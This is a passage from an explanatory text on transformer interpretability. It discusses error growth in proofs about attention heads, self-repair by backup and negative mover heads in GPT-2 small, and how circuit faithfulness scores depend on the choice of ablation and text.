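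Errors also grow when matrices multiply. A head's table of attention scores is a product of four matrices: the embedding matrix, which appears twice, the query matrix and the key matrix. If the account gets each one wrong by up to 10% of its size, the error in the product can be as large as 1.1⁴ − 1 = 46% of the product of their sizes. The softmax, the OV circuit and the comparison of logits then add their own errors.

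Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about the OV circuit, and the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the models. They left larger models with MLPs and layer normalisation to future work. One option they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases. In the example above, this would mean allowing for an error of about 1 instead of 10, but the result would no longer be a proof.

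### When later heads compensate

Ablation has a problem of its own, which is self-repair by later components such as the backup movers in the circuit for indirect objects. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component compensates when all the mover heads are missing. If a component contributes x to the logit difference before the ablation and y after it, its share of the repair is

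(y − x) / Σ (y − x)

where the sum runs over all later components. Suppose a negative mover's contribution changes from −2 to −0.8 and the other components gain 1.8 in total. The negative mover's share is then 1.2 / 3 = 40%, although its contribution is still negative. In GPT-2 small, the two negative movers together accounted for 39% of the repair. They work differently from the backup movers:

| Head | When the movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the movers are gone |
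|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mover | attends to it more | lowers its logit | lowers it less |
| Backup mover | attends to it less | raises its logit | raises it more |

Copy suppression explains the first row, since there is less to suppress once the movers stop predicting the name. The second row is less clear. Removing the direction in the movers' output that predicts the name hardly affected most of the backup movers, so something else in the output must signal to them that the movers are active.

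Self-repair could affect the comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads. If models compensate better for missing induction heads than for missing function-vector heads, the drop in few-shot accuracy would understate what induction heads do in an intact model. Comparing them with random heads doesn't rule this out.

### Scores that depend on the method of ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect objects was 87% faithful. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this figure depends on choices that look like technical details, such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to treat all positions in the text alike. No two of the seven earlier works that Miller and colleagues compared made the same set of choices.

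The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages and distinguishing between positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well above 100%. This is worrying because the circuit is a claim about connections. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so it probably lacks something that weakens this effect in the full model. Ignoring positions lowered the scores, as did using outputs from other sentences instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

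The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first, as Wang and colleagues did. If we divide first, the circuit scores 200% and 80%, which average 140%. In practice, the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

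A compiled model shows why it is difficult to settle on a single correct ablation method. The program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens needs information about positions, which its head reads directly from the input. This information is the same for every text of a given length, so the connection looks irrelevant when the input is replaced with another such text, but essential when the input is replaced with zeros, which destroys the information. Three automatic search methods recovered the compiled circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct answer using the same kind of ablation as the search.

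The choice of ablation thus partly determines the task. For indirect objects, zero ablation also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next, while mean ablation leaves that information in place. We also can't rank accounts by comparing the 87% for this circuit with the 76.9% for head 10.7 or the 89% for induction in a two-layer model, because each percentage has a different zero point and measures a different kind of damage.

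### From narrow tasks to ordinary text

The choice of text matters as much as the choice of ablation. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own and earlier work that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a fortunate case, because copy suppression explains its behaviour on two narrow tasks and most of what it does elsewhere. On sentences with two names, the head appeared to oppose the right answer, and on repeated random tokens it opposed induction more strongly than any other head in the model.

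An account can also explain less of the behaviour in a broader sample. The causal scrubbing scores for induction were lower when the team included all tokens instead of only those after which induction tends to help. Those texts were 300 tokens long, so the test did not cover attention over longer distances. Luger and colleagues point out that researchers have focused less on heads that often attend over long distances, which may matter for how a system prompt guides a model through a long conversation.
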